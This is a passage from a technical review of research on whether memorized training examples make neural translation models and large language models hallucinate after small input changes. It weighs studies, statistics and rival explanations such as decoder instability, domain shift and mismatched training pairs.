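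Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) with one pass over the recovered translations and 10,000 random training pairs. For the memorized sentences with recovered translations, the COMET-QE score rose from 54.57 to 68.94 without an exclamation mark in the input, about half the improvement that the exclamation mark had produced. BLEU on a separate test set rose from 32.9 to 33.5, so fine-tuning did not harm general quality.

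This shows that a model can partly unlearn particular memorized translations. It does not show that the model became less rigid elsewhere, because the researchers tested it on the same sentences whose corrected translations they had added. They also did not train a comparison model on the 10,000 random pairs alone, and that training might itself have weakened some of the memorized translations.

### Could the 2021 test have counted corrections?

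Adding an exclamation mark at the front is almost the same perturbation that Raunak and colleagues used in 2021, when they inserted one common token before the first word. In the later study, the change in output was usually an improvement. The 2021 test counted a large enough change as a hallucination, because it compared the new output with the model's old output and not with the reference. If the old output was a bad memorized translation, the test could have counted a correction as a hallucination.

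One of the five published examples from the 2021 memorized set shows how this could happen. Its German source repeats "beweg dich! nein!" ("move! no!") three times, but the English reference is only "move. no. move. no." Suppose the model has memorized this reference and reproduces it exactly. The sentence then easily passes the first filter, which requires some overlap with the reference. Now suppose the inserted token makes the model translate normally and output "move! no! move! no! move! no!", which is closer to the German.

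Punctuation marks are separate tokens in the 2021 corpus. The old output therefore contains pairs such as "move ." and ". no", while the new one contains pairs such as "move !" and "! no". The two outputs share the words "move" and "no" but no pair of neighbouring tokens, so without smoothing the adjusted BLEU is zero and the better translation counts as a hallucination. The same would happen if the memorized "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble." became "yum, yum, yum, yum."

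This possibility is inferred from the scoring rule and the later results. Neither study tested it, and it is unknown how many of the 2021 hallucinations were really corrections. The Turkish–English model provides some indirect support. It was trained on 182,000 pairs from transcribed talks, a corpus similar in size and type to the one from 2021, and for sentences that occurred once, changing the first word stopped the model from producing the memorized output in 90% of cases. But those sentences were selected for extractive memorization, and it is unclear how many sentences in the 2021 memorized set would also meet that definition.

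Most corrections would probably not be miscounted as hallucinations. If the reference leaves something out, a fuller translation will usually repeat most of its words. "Viktor Emanuel II von Italien" contains the whole memorized name, so it would score far above the cut-off of 0.01. A correction is more likely to count as a hallucination if the reference is completely wrong, but Dankers and colleagues found that models hardly learn such examples. The remaining risk is mainly with short or repetitive texts and free translations, where a correct alternative may share no word pair with the memorized one.

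Corrections could account for the main result only if they were very common. With the chrF ranking, at least 44 of the 51 fragile memorized sentences would have to be false alarms before the difference stopped being significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test. A sentence is a false alarm only if all its flagged outputs are acceptable, and the 51 sentences had an average of 8.5 flagged outputs each. Fewer false alarms would still make memorized sentences look more fragile than they are.

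The models used to estimate memorization could help separate the two cases. For each memorized sentence, at least two of them had not trained on it, so their translations show how a model translates the sentence using only general knowledge. If the flagged output resembles those translations, the inserted token probably only stopped the model from reproducing the memorized translation. If the output resembles neither those translations nor the reference, a hallucination is more likely. A person would still need to check the results, since models that did not train on an unusual sentence may translate it badly.

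### Memorization in distilled models

In Dankers and Raunak's distillation study, the student models produced 31% more oscillatory hallucinations than the baselines, and their extractive memorization rate was 57% higher on average.

This rate is the share of sentences that are extractively memorized, out of those whose original translation the model reproduces exactly. For English–German, it rose from 0.36% (about 12,000 sentences) in the baseline to 0.63% (about 22,000) in the student. This is surprising because the students had never seen most of the original translations.

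The students also memorized translations that the teacher had generated. For example, when given only the first four words of the English source "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic AmarillasLatinas.net", the student still produced the German for the whole phrase, including the website name. The teacher did not include the name when given the same four words, so the student had developed this rigid response on its own.

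The results for the individual language pairs, calculated here from the published rates, do not fit well with the idea that the extra memorization caused the extra hallucinations.

| Language pair | Extractive memorization, student compared with baseline | Oscillatory hallucinations, student compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | +76% | +50% |
| Polish–English | +71% | −8% |
| French–German | +58% | +62% |
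| English–Polish | +40% | +12% |
| German–English | +39% | +39% |

Across the five language pairs, the correlation between the rise in memorization and the rise in hallucinations is almost exactly zero. If one caused the other, the pairs with the largest rise in memorization should tend to have the largest rise in hallucinations. But five pairs are too few to rule out a link, and the hallucination rates are so low that rounding affects the percentages. In English–German, for example, the rate rose from 14 to 21 per 100,000 sentences.

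Counterfactual memorization, the kind measured in 2021, followed a different pattern from extractive memorization. Dankers and Raunak estimated memorization values for models of the teacher's size and checked how the smaller models handled the highest-scoring sentences. The teachers reproduced these translations especially well, as expected from the definition. The students and baselines reproduced them less well than translations with lower values, probably because smaller models have less capacity for exceptions. The estimates were rough, particularly for language pairs other than English–German, where they relied on only two models per pair. Still, unusually faithful copying of these sentences is unlikely to explain the students' extra hallucinations.

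The study counted only natural hallucinations, so it cannot show whether extractively memorized sentences are more fragile when perturbed. Its measure of detached hallucinations also overlaps with rigidity. The researchers counted a translation as detached if the model gave it for at least five different source sentences, unless its estimated quality was high. If a model wrote "Warum in Peru studieren?" for five different kinds of course, that translation could meet this definition. The students' 14% increase in detached hallucinations may therefore partly reflect the same behaviour as the increase in extractive memorization. Oscillatory hallucinations are easier to distinguish from extractive memorization, because the detector looks for a pair of words repeated many times within one output.

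The fine-tuning experiment is more informative about cause, because it changed the teachers and measured both outcomes. Extra training on sentence pairs that the teachers already translated well cut their oscillatory hallucinations by 55% but reduced their extractive memorization by an average of only 13.1%. Training on random pairs reduced memorization by 7.5% but slightly increased oscillatory hallucinations. A model can thus memorize somewhat less without hallucinating less. This evidence is modest, because the effect of random data on memorization varied considerably among the language pairs, and a 7.5% reduction might be too small to visibly affect hallucinations. But the 55% fall in hallucinations after training on the well-translated pairs probably had a cause other than the 13.1% fall in memorization.

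Extractive memorization and oscillatory hallucinations also did not always change together when Dankers and Raunak varied other parts of the set-up. When the teacher used a wider beam search to generate the training translations, the students' oscillatory hallucinations fell below the baseline rate, but in French–German their extractive memorization stayed above the baseline at every width tested. In English–German, a smaller student memorized less but produced about as many oscillatory hallucinations. A student as large as the teacher memorized less than the teacher but hallucinated more. The two behaviors may share a cause, such as noise in the training data, but changing one does not reliably change the other.

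## Why might memorization cause this failure, and what else could?

Memorization values help predict which sentences a model will hallucinate on, but they don't explain how one extra word can ruin a translation. Memorization itself is one possible cause. Competing explanations are an unstable decoder, unfamiliar text, poor use of the source sentence and mismatched training pairs.

### A translation that depends on a few cues

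A model has to learn an exception to reproduce the Dutch reference that leaves out the adventure in Alaska. The sentence itself is the only evidence of when the exception applies, so the model can rely on any cue that identifies the sentence, such as a rare word or the first word.

Suppose someone adds "and" to the front of the memorized sentence. Common kinds of sentence occur in the corpus both with and without such a word, so the model can learn that it changes their translation very little. But the memorized sentence occurs in only one form, so if the extra word disrupts the cue, no similar training example constrains what the model writes instead.

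This explains why the memorized translation might disappear, but not why a hallucination should replace it. The model could fall back on ordinary translation, as it often did in *Finding Memo* when the researchers put an exclamation mark in front of the sentence. One possible reason it hallucinates instead is that the extra word only partly disrupts the cue, so the model starts the memorized translation but cannot continue it. Another is that the model never learned to translate this kind of sentence in the ordinary way.

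### Support from classification

The closest formal result concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to a class. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that fit wrong labels in their training data. These classifiers can still be accurate on ordinary test data, so the paper examines their adversarial error, the share of inputs for which at least one change of limited size produces a wrong answer.

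Their theorem assumes that much of the data lies in k small regions of radius ρ, and that all inputs in a region have the same true class. Someone then flips each training label at random with probability η, and the classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones. Suppose the regions together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, and each contains at least c₂/k. If the number of training examples m satisfies

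m ≥ k/(ηc₂) × ln(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial error for changes of up to 2ρ is at least c₁.

The proof works because, with this many examples, every region probably contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a region are at most 2ρ apart, so a change of at most 2ρ can turn any input in the region into the mislabelled example, which the classifier gets wrong. With 100 equally common regions that cover all the data and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 examples are enough for a 95% chance that every input is vulnerable. Even then, the classifier might be wrong only at the roughly 760 mislabelled points.

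Sanyal and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. They trained a network on noisy copies of one "0" and one "1", with some of the copies mislabelled. The network's test error could stay near zero while its error on adversarially altered images rose sharply. Most of the altered images that fooled the network were close to mislabelled training images in its internal representation.

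For translation, this support is indirect. In the theorem, a change moves an ordinary input towards a memorized mistake, whereas Raunak and colleagues started from a memorized sentence and moved away. The theorem is closer to the rigid outputs in *Finding Memo*, where altered sentences still received a memorized translation. It also concerns the worst possible change, which an attacker may have to search for, rather than one that uses an arbitrary common word.

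Rare correct examples also differ from mislabelled ones in how fitting them affects similar images. Fitting the label "dog" to a training image of a cat creates errors on similar images, because their correct label is "cat". If the image instead shows a rare breed of dog, fitting the label should help with similar images, as Feldman's long-tail argument requires. The proof does not cover this case, because it requires a mislabelled example that the change to the input can reach.

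A model can get a rare example right but fail when the input changes slightly, if it applies the right answer to too small an area around that example. Sanyal and colleagues illustrated this with points in circles of different sizes, where each circle belonged to one class. A model trained the ordinary way classified every circle correctly but left very narrow margins around many of them, so a small step outside could change the answer. Adversarial training, which uses altered inputs, produced wider margins around the large circles but led the model to misclassify the small ones. This is close to what the 2021 hypothesis requires, but the demonstration is in two dimensions and does not prove that the same happens in translation.

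Real images showed a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong tended to have high memorization values. Stronger adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered test images, from 95.25% with ordinary training to 81.62% at the strongest setting. Raunak and colleagues proposed preventing memorization as one remedy, but this might make translations more stable at the expense of quality on rare kinds of text.

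However, adversarial training did not prevent all memorization. When the researchers gave random labels to 15% of the digits in the standard MNIST collection, the adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. Roughly 8,000 of the random labels must have been wrong, so the network had still fitted most of the wrong labels.

Other theoretical work shows that whether fitting odd examples makes a model fragile depends on the type of noise and the training method. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that a standard way of fitting noisy data with large linear models leaves them vulnerable even when the true relationship is robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the guarantee for label noise, but its experiments suggest that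 natural labelling errors do less harm than uniformly random ones. However, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, showed that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and still be nearly as robust as possible to moderate changes.

### Attention in memorized sentences

Raunak and colleagues compared the attention weights for the two sets in the decoder's last layer. The average entropy was 1.85 for the memorized set and 2.70 for the random set. Entropy is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention. If the researchers used natural logarithms, these values correspond to attention spread evenly over about 6 and 15 tokens. The last source token received 35% of the attention in the memorized set and 25% in the random set.

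Earlier studies had found similarly concentrated attention in hallucinated translations, so Raunak and colleagues took the measurements as further evidence of a link between memorization and hallucination. The pattern also fits the idea that a model recognizes a memorized sentence from a few cues. But the shared pattern doesn't show that memorization causes hallucination, and sentence length alone could produce it. Attention spread evenly over five tokens has an entropy of 1.61 and gives each token 20%, while over 15 tokens it has an entropy of 2.71 and gives each about 7%. If the memorized sentences were shorter, they would tend to show both differences even without memorization.

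The averages also include memorized sentences that never triggered a hallucination. Under the BLEU ranking, which Raunak and colleagues used by default after the first comparison, these were 58 of the 100 memorized sentences. If attention was as concentrated for those 58 as for the 42 that did trigger one, concentrated attention might be a sign of memorization but could not explain which sentences fail.

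Attention to the end of the source is a particularly weak sign of hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues selected translations where the model gave the end-of-sentence marker an unusually large share of its attention, and human annotators judged almost all of them correct. To show that attention patterns cause hallucinations, researchers would have to change the attention weights directly and check whether the hallucinations disappeared.

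### An unstable decoder

A decoder can magnify a small change in the input because each token it generates depends on the ones before it. Suppose the two most likely first tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. An extra word in the source may reverse their order, and every later token may then differ. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this instability in networks that hallucinated.

The best evidence for this account comes from natural hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that the model had given unusually low probabilities. For each source sentence, they generated ten alternatives while randomly switching off parts of the network, and another model chose the best one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds. Since a slightly different version of the network could usually translate the sentence,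 Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation.

But when the 2018 researchers replaced the LSTM cells in their model with a type that cannot behave chaotically, hallucinations became more frequent. Instability also does not explain why memorized sentences should be the most affected. A model normally assigns a high probability to a translation it has memorized, so an alternative should rarely be almost as probable. The extra word would have to lower the probability of the memorized translation before an unstable decoder could make the output worse.

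### Unfamiliar text and exposure bias

Exposure bias could explain why a model does not recover from a bad start. In standard training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but when it generates text, it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes that never occurred in training.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, linked hallucination to domain shift, which occurs when a model has to translate a different kind of text from the kind it was trained on. They trained German–English models on medical text and asked two native German speakers to judge the translations. The models hallucinated on 1% to 2% of medical sentences and on 33% to 35% of sentences from four other domains, including law and film subtitles. One model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass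 it."

The researchers then compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of unrelated medical sentences of the same length. On text from other domains, the correct translation had a clear advantage only in the first few tokens. After that, the unrelated sentence was about as probable, so the probabilities did little to steer a model that started wrongly back to the source.

Wang and Sennrich tried to reduce exposure bias with minimum risk training, which trains a model further using scores for complete translations it has generated itself. The hallucination rate outside the medical domain fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for another. Exposure bias therefore seems to contribute, but most of the hallucinations remained. Hallucinations became more common with wider beams, whereas the 2018 study found fewer with beam search than with greedy decoding, so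 the effect of the search method seems to depend on the setting.

Adding one common word hardly moves a sentence into another domain, but a memorized sentence may already be unlike the rest of the corpus, and the model may handle it well only because it was in the training data. While the model reproduces the reference, exposure bias does no harm, because each new token follows a beginning the model saw in training. If the extra word changes the first token, the model has to continue an unfamiliar translation of an unusual sentence, which resembles the situation Wang and Sennrich studied.

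### Poor use of the source sentence

A model may also hallucinate because it relies too much on the translation so far and too little on the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this reliance with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method traces a prediction back through the network and divides it among the source tokens and the earlier output tokens, so that their contributions add up to 1.

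When an English–French model had to continue from an unrelated French beginning, the source's contribution fell sharply, even if the beginning was a single token. The contribution was generally higher in models trained on more data, from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. The 2021 subset models were trained on only about 101,000 pairs each, so they might have used the source even less, although these experiments did not test such small corpora.

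The researchers supplied those unrelated beginnings, so the outputs only imitated hallucinations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) examined real ones in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They altered an English–Chinese model's training sentences by misspelling or capitalizing words or inserting a token at the front, and collected 2,200 hallucinations. The source contributed slightly more in total to the hallucinations than to the translations of the unaltered sentences. The end-of-sentence marker supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in the original translations, so it did not account for the failures either.

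The source contributions were distributed differently in hallucinations. They came from fewer tokens, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, and stayed almost the same from one output token to the next, whereas in normal translations they shifted as the translation progressed. A small detector based on these patterns also worked well on natural hallucinations. It ranked a random hallucination above a random other translation about 91% of the time for German–English and 97% for English–Chinese.

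This finding fits the idea that the model depends on a few cues, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how strongly the model had memorized the sentences. The static pattern could also result from hallucination, since an unrelated output gives the model no source words to follow in order. The study's results also weaken the 2021 attention evidence because, for hallucinations without repetitive loops, attention weights and relevance propagation gave opposite results on how concentrated and how static the contributions were.

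### Mismatched training pairs

Natural hallucinations may have a simpler cause than memorization, which is training pairs whose translation does not belong to the source. Raunak and colleagues tested this by adding 21,000 such pairs to a German–English corpus of 160,000 pairs. They trained a separate model for each pattern of bad pairs and checked its translations of 21 sentences by hand. The last column shows BLEU on the regular test set.

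| Pairs added | Outputs that copied a training target | Outputs that oscillated | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 33.65 |
| 21,000 different sources with 21,000 unrelated targets | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 33.75 |
| 21 targets, each with 1,000 different sources | 8 of 21 (38.09%) | 1 of 21 (4.76%) | 33.26 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 (76.19%) | 34.03 |
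| 21 mismatched pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | Not reported | Not reported | 33.89 |

If many different sources share one target, the model learns to give the same output for very different inputs. It often produced one of the shared targets when given the 21 test sentences, which it had not seen as sources. If one source has a thousand unrelated targets, no single translation fits them all, and the model repeated common phrases instead. In this case, the 21 test sentences were the sources paired with the bad targets in training. The unrelated one-to-one pairs also caused hallucinations in 7 of the 21 outputs, but those outputs neither copied a training target nor oscillated.

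The percentages come from only 21 sentences, and the effects were weaker from English to German, with 2 copied targets (9.52%) and 10 oscillating outputs (47.61%). Chance could easily explain the 2 copies, but not the 10 oscillations. Domain shift may also have contributed, since the added sentences came mainly from WMT data and the main corpus came from talks. The model may have associated WMT-like text with wrong translations, which would also help explain why BLEU on the talks barely changed.

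The model perfectly reproduced the wrong translations in the pairs repeated 1,000 times, yet BLEU on the regular test set was no lower than without those pairs. Memorizing a mistake doesn't necessarily damage other translations, although BLEU could miss a few rare hallucinations.

Bad translations can multiply when a model generates training data for another model. Raunak and colleagues counted likely hallucinations with an automatic rule that flagged poorly matching translations if they recurred for different sources or repeated phrases unusually often. The rule flagged 41 in the original corpus, 120 after a model without added noise retranslated it for distillation, and 688 after the shared-target model did. They also tested back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by translating text from the target language into the source language. On a million sentences, the shared-target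 model produced 7,280 likely hallucinations. The rule checked only the 10,000 translations that matched their sources worst, so it flagged nearly three quarters of those it checked. It missed most oscillations, and the researchers did not train new models on the generated data to see whether those models hallucinated more.

Exact copying is probably an extreme case. Guerreiro and colleagues found that, in their cleaner setting, only 4 of 44 distinct, fully detached hallucinations exactly copied training translations, although the others contained long passages that appeared often in the training data.

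These experiments used unaltered input, so they cannot show that mismatched pairs make a translation more likely to fail when someone adds a word. Badly mismatched pairs also tend to have low memorization values, so few of them should be in the memorized set. They might still affect what the model writes after a memorized translation fails, for example by making a stock sentence more likely.

### What each account predicts

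The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for a strongly memorized sentence before and after someone adds a word.

| Account | Before the extra word | After the extra word |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Models trained on the sentence nearly copy the reference | Those models fail more often than models not trained on it |
| Unstable decoder | The translation is good, but another is almost as probable | Small random changes to the network often restore a good translation |
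| Domain shift and exposure bias | Models not trained on the sentence already translate it badly | An early wrong token leads to more errors, and minimum risk training reduces them |
| Poor use of the source | Source contributions move through the sentence | Contributions fall in total, or stay fixed on a few tokens |
| Mismatched pairs | The output is wrong if the model has learned a wrong reference | The output copies another training target or repeats phrases |

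Several of these explanations could apply to the same failure. A loose reference may force the model to memorize, an extra word may then disrupt the cue, and exposure bias may keep the model from recovering after a wrong first token. Static use of the source could be a symptom of this failure to recover. Memorization and domain shift are more direct alternatives, because if domain shift is the cause, a model should have trouble with an unusual sentence even if it never trained on it.

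Researchers could search the training data for the translations flagged in the 2021 experiment to see how many are copies, and generate each one again with small random changes to the network to see how many result from instability. They could also test minimum risk training. If it removed most of the hallucinations without lowering the memorization values, exposure bias would be a better target for a remedy, even if a disrupted memory had started the failure.

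## Does the link hold in current large language models?

The experiments described so far used models that only translate. Many people now translate with large language models, which learn to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text and can then do many kinds of tasks on request. Raunak and colleagues expected their result to apply to larger translation models too. Since then, some researchers have made small changes to the input of large models and counted the failures, while others have measured what such models memorize. Very few have done both, and none of them tested the leading models of 2026.

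### Small changes to the source sentence

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, repeated the perturbation test on five larger systems. Three are M2M models with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters, which cover 100 languages and were trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. The fourth, SMaLL100, is a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M model. The fifth is the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, a general language model based on GPT-3.5.

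The researchers had each system translate English sentences from FLORES into 31 languages, before and after they misspelled words, changed capitalization or inserted a common token at the start. They measured quality with a version of BLEU suited to many languages, on a hundred-point scale. They kept a sentence for the test if all five systems scored above 9 on it and it was among the best-translated fifth for that language. They counted a hallucination if a system's score fell below 3 after the change. Both scores are based on the reference translation, so this test is less likely than the 2021 one to count a corrected translation as a hallucination.

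| System | 7 low-resource languages | 19 mid-resource languages | 5 high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% (18) | 0.009% (2) | 0.017% (1) |
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 0.261% (22) | 0.140% (32) | 0% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% (7) | 0.035% (8) | 0% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% (25) | 0.017% (4) | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% (5) | 0.183% (42) | 0% |

Low-resource languages are those with little translated text to train on. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published rates, assuming about 1,206 trials per language (402 sentences with three changes each).

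Hallucinations were rare in all five systems. The largest M2M model produced about 29 in roughly 37,000 trials, or 0.08%. The random training sentences in the 2021 study had a similar rate, with 8 hallucinations in 9,000 trials, although the two tests differ too much for a close comparison. The 2021 hypothesis is about memorized sentences, and this test contained none that were known to be memorized. Guerreiro and colleagues deliberately chose test sets that did not overlap with M2M's training data. ChatGPT may have seen some of the sentences in training, but nobody knows which because its training data are secret.

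ChatGPT also failed differently from the other systems. It answered in the wrong language, added unrequested text, or declined to translate, but it never fell into the repetitive loops that were common in the others. Most of its hallucinations disappeared when the researchers asked again, which suggests that they arose by chance during generation. The researchers used ChatGPT's default settings, under which it picks tokens partly at random, so some of the 47 failures might have happened without any change to the input. Translating each unaltered sentence several times would show how many of the failures chance could explain.

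The study came closest to examining memorization when it counted natural hallucinations. More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and M2M models often produced the same toxic text for different source sentences. The researchers found reference translations that exactly matched such outputs in the web data behind M2M. This resembles the 2021 experiment in which many sources shared one mismatched target. The finding shows that large models can reproduce memorized translations for the wrong source sentences, but not that slightly changing the sentences originally paired with those translations causes hallucinations.

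Domain shift, a rival explanation, also looks weaker at this scale. The M2M models did not hallucinate consistently more on medical text than on Wikipedia text, perhaps because the billions of web sentences they were trained on cover most domains.

### Misspellings and garbled prompts

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, used much heavier noise. They put a typing error into 10% to 100% of the words in FLORES sentences and measured how fast translation quality fell. They compared OPUS models, which are small and handle one language pair each, with NLLB, a 3.3-billion-parameter translation model for 202 languages, and with two language models, Tower (7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5. The table gives the English–German results. The last four columns show the estimated loss in COMET points if every word contained the error.

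| Model | COMET on clean text | Two letters swapped | Letter missing | Letter doubled | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | 73.61 | 69.40 | 56.35 | 74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | 22.45 | 22.13 | 3.73 | 26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | 19.42 | 18.42 | 3.21 | 28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | 3.89 | 6.59 | 1.14 | 8.19 |

On clean text the four models score within four points of each other, but the errors severely degrade OPUS's translations and barely affect GPT-3.5's. NLLB and Tower were built without any special technique against noise. Size and the number of languages do not fully explain the gain in robustness. An NLLB model with 1.3 billion parameters was almost as robust as the larger one, while the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M model lost nearly as much quality as OPUS. The M2M model had hallucinated only about 15 times in the 2023 test, so a model can lose a lot of quality under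 heavy noise and still rarely hallucinate after one small change.

The researchers also translated real social media posts and versions that people had cleaned up, then compared the two outputs, much like the before-and-after comparison of 2021. For English–German, the BLEU score between the two outputs was 82.1 for OPUS and about 87 for the two language models, so the posts' irregular spelling changed little of the translations' wording.

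These results are averages, which can hide rare failures. A loss of four points could mean that every translation became slightly worse or that 5% of them lost 80 points each. Peters and Martins did not count hallucinations or memorized sentences. Their study is evidence against a typo in an ordinary sentence making a large model fail, but the model could still fail badly on typos in the few sentences it has memorized.

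More recent work on translation by language models mostly disturbs something other than the source sentence. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) garbled the instruction and left the source intact. Models often translated correctly even when a person could not read the instruction, though they sometimes asked what the user wanted. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) gave models sentences containing idioms, along with unreliable background information. The models relied too heavily on this information, and their attention shifted to it from the idiom. In *TransClean* (2026), "noise" means unwanted output, such as explanations or text in the wrong language, which were also among ChatGPT's failures in 2023. *Lius* (2026) does alter source sentences, but only in a few examples for one model that translates into Kupang Malay. That model mostly preserved the meaning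 despite the typos. None of these studies relates the failures to how strongly a model had memorized a sentence.

### Fragility as a sign of memorization

The most direct research on memorization and small input changes together concerns programming. Developers measure language models on public sets of programming problems, and a model trained on the solutions may look better than it is. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried to find such cases without access to the training data. They relied on what they call the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which holds that performance on memorized content drops abruptly after a minor change to the input, while performance based on general understanding declines gradually.

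They altered each problem at five increasing strengths. Another model paraphrased the problems in English, and in problems that contained code, they gave random names to more and more variables. A model answered each version three times, and its sensitivity was the largest drop in average score from one strength to the next. For example, a model that scores 0.90 on the original problem and then 0.85, 0.80, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 has a sensitivity of 0.40, because its largest drop is from 0.80 to 0.40. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.30 in five equal steps ends at the same score but has a sensitivity of only 0.12.

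The study covered eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters and 19 sets of problems. The table gives the main results.

| Problems | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Writing code, most models | Below 0.4 |
| Writing code, StarCoder on the APPS problems | About 0.8 |
| Writing tests for code | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Repairing bugs from Defects4J | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Repairing bugs from other collections | 0.5 to 0.8 |
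| Detecting security flaws from CVEFixes | Below 0.1 |
| Detecting security flaws from other collections | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Describing code in words | Below 0.3 |

Researchers had long suspected that models had memorized Defects4J and CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues take the low values as a sign that the models may have learned general patterns from these datasets instead.

None of this can support the claim that memorization makes a model fragile, because the method assumes it. If researchers call a problem memorized because performance drops sharply when they reword it, every memorized problem is fragile by definition. Raunak and colleagues avoided this circularity by calculating memorization values from unaltered sentences before perturbing them.

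Testing the hypothesis requires problems whose training history is known, and the study offers one small test of this kind. StarCoder's training data included two of the study's problem sets, APPS and CodeContest. Its sensitivity was exceptionally high on APPS, as the hypothesis predicts, but much lower on the other code-writing sets, including CodeContest. Training on a set of problems was therefore not enough to produce such high sensitivity.

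High and low values also have other possible causes. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model with gaps in its knowledge may solve the original problem but lack the skill to solve a reworded one, which would produce a high value. They also suggest that a model may learn to tolerate changes to a problem that occurs very often in its training data, in which case a thoroughly memorized problem would have a low value. Finally, a model that does poorly on the original problems has little performance to lose. If this was true of the models tested on CVEFixes, it alone could have kept their sensitivity below 0.1.

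### Losing a memorized continuation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, measured memorization before they changed anything. They used Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training text. They took about 10,000 passages of 64 tokens from that text, gave a model the first 32 tokens of each, and scored its output by the share of two-token sequences in the true continuation that also occurred in the output. They counted a passage as memorized if its score was above 0.5.

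They then inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in the first half of each passage. When they replaced 30 tokens, the largest model's scores fell by 0.6 for memorized passages and by 0.01 for the others. The contrast resembles the one from 2021, but much of it follows from the set-up, because memorized passages start with higher scores and can therefore lose more. A passage that scores 0.05 can lose at most 0.05. Replacing 30 of 32 tokens is also a large change, which leaves almost nothing to identify the passage.

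The outcome also differs from a hallucination. A model that no longer recites a passage may write a sensible continuation of the altered text, which users would normally want.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy, or how well a reader could predict parts of a text from the rest. They report that 79% of the memorized passages had low redundancy. When they disturbed half of the given tokens, low-redundancy passages lost about 0.16 and high-redundancy passages about 0.08. But their abstract states the opposite, that more redundant content is easier to memorize and more fragile. The redundancy formula may be the source of this contradiction. As printed, it gives higher values to more varied text and always lies between 1 and 2, yet the reported averages run from 4.15 to 4.45. These averages would make sense as entropies in bits, which cannot exceed 5 for 32 tokens. In that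 case, the "low-redundancy" passages would be the repetitive ones, like several of the printed examples from 2021. Until someone recalculates the values, the study is weak evidence about which kinds of memorized text are fragile.

Other results on memorized text also conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite Stoehr and colleagues (2024), who found that models still recited memorized paragraphs after considerable changes to the text. They also cite Xie and colleagues (2025), who found that slight changes caused failures in logical reasoning.

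### Facts learned in one wording

A memorized fact is useful only if a model can recall it when someone asks in new words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies alone, then on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half.

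The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly, but how well they answered depended on how varied the biographies were.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

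Neither a larger model nor more passes through the data solved the problem for people with a single biography. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the models' internal state at different points in a biography. In a model trained on one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the whole preceding text. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six facts near the beginning, when the model had seen little more than the name.

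This is the best evidence so far that recall of a memorized text can depend on accidental cues, which is one proposed reason why an extra word might ruin a memorized translation. It also supports Raunak and colleagues' untested remedy of adding similar training examples. Giving some people varied biographies even improved the answers about people who had only one. Facts can also be made accessible without varied biographies. When the training data included the questions and answers about the first half from the start, a model answered 86.6% of the questions about the second half after seeing only one biography per person.

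A detached translation ignores its source sentence, which contains everything the translation should say. A wrong answer in this experiment is a different failure, because a question about someone's birthplace does not contain the answer. A model that cannot retrieve the memorized fact has to guess, and it will usually name a city. Turning a biography into a question also changes the input far more than adding "und" to the front of a sentence. Still, small translation models trained on 100,000 sentences may resemble these small language models in that both are trained on only one form of each rare item.

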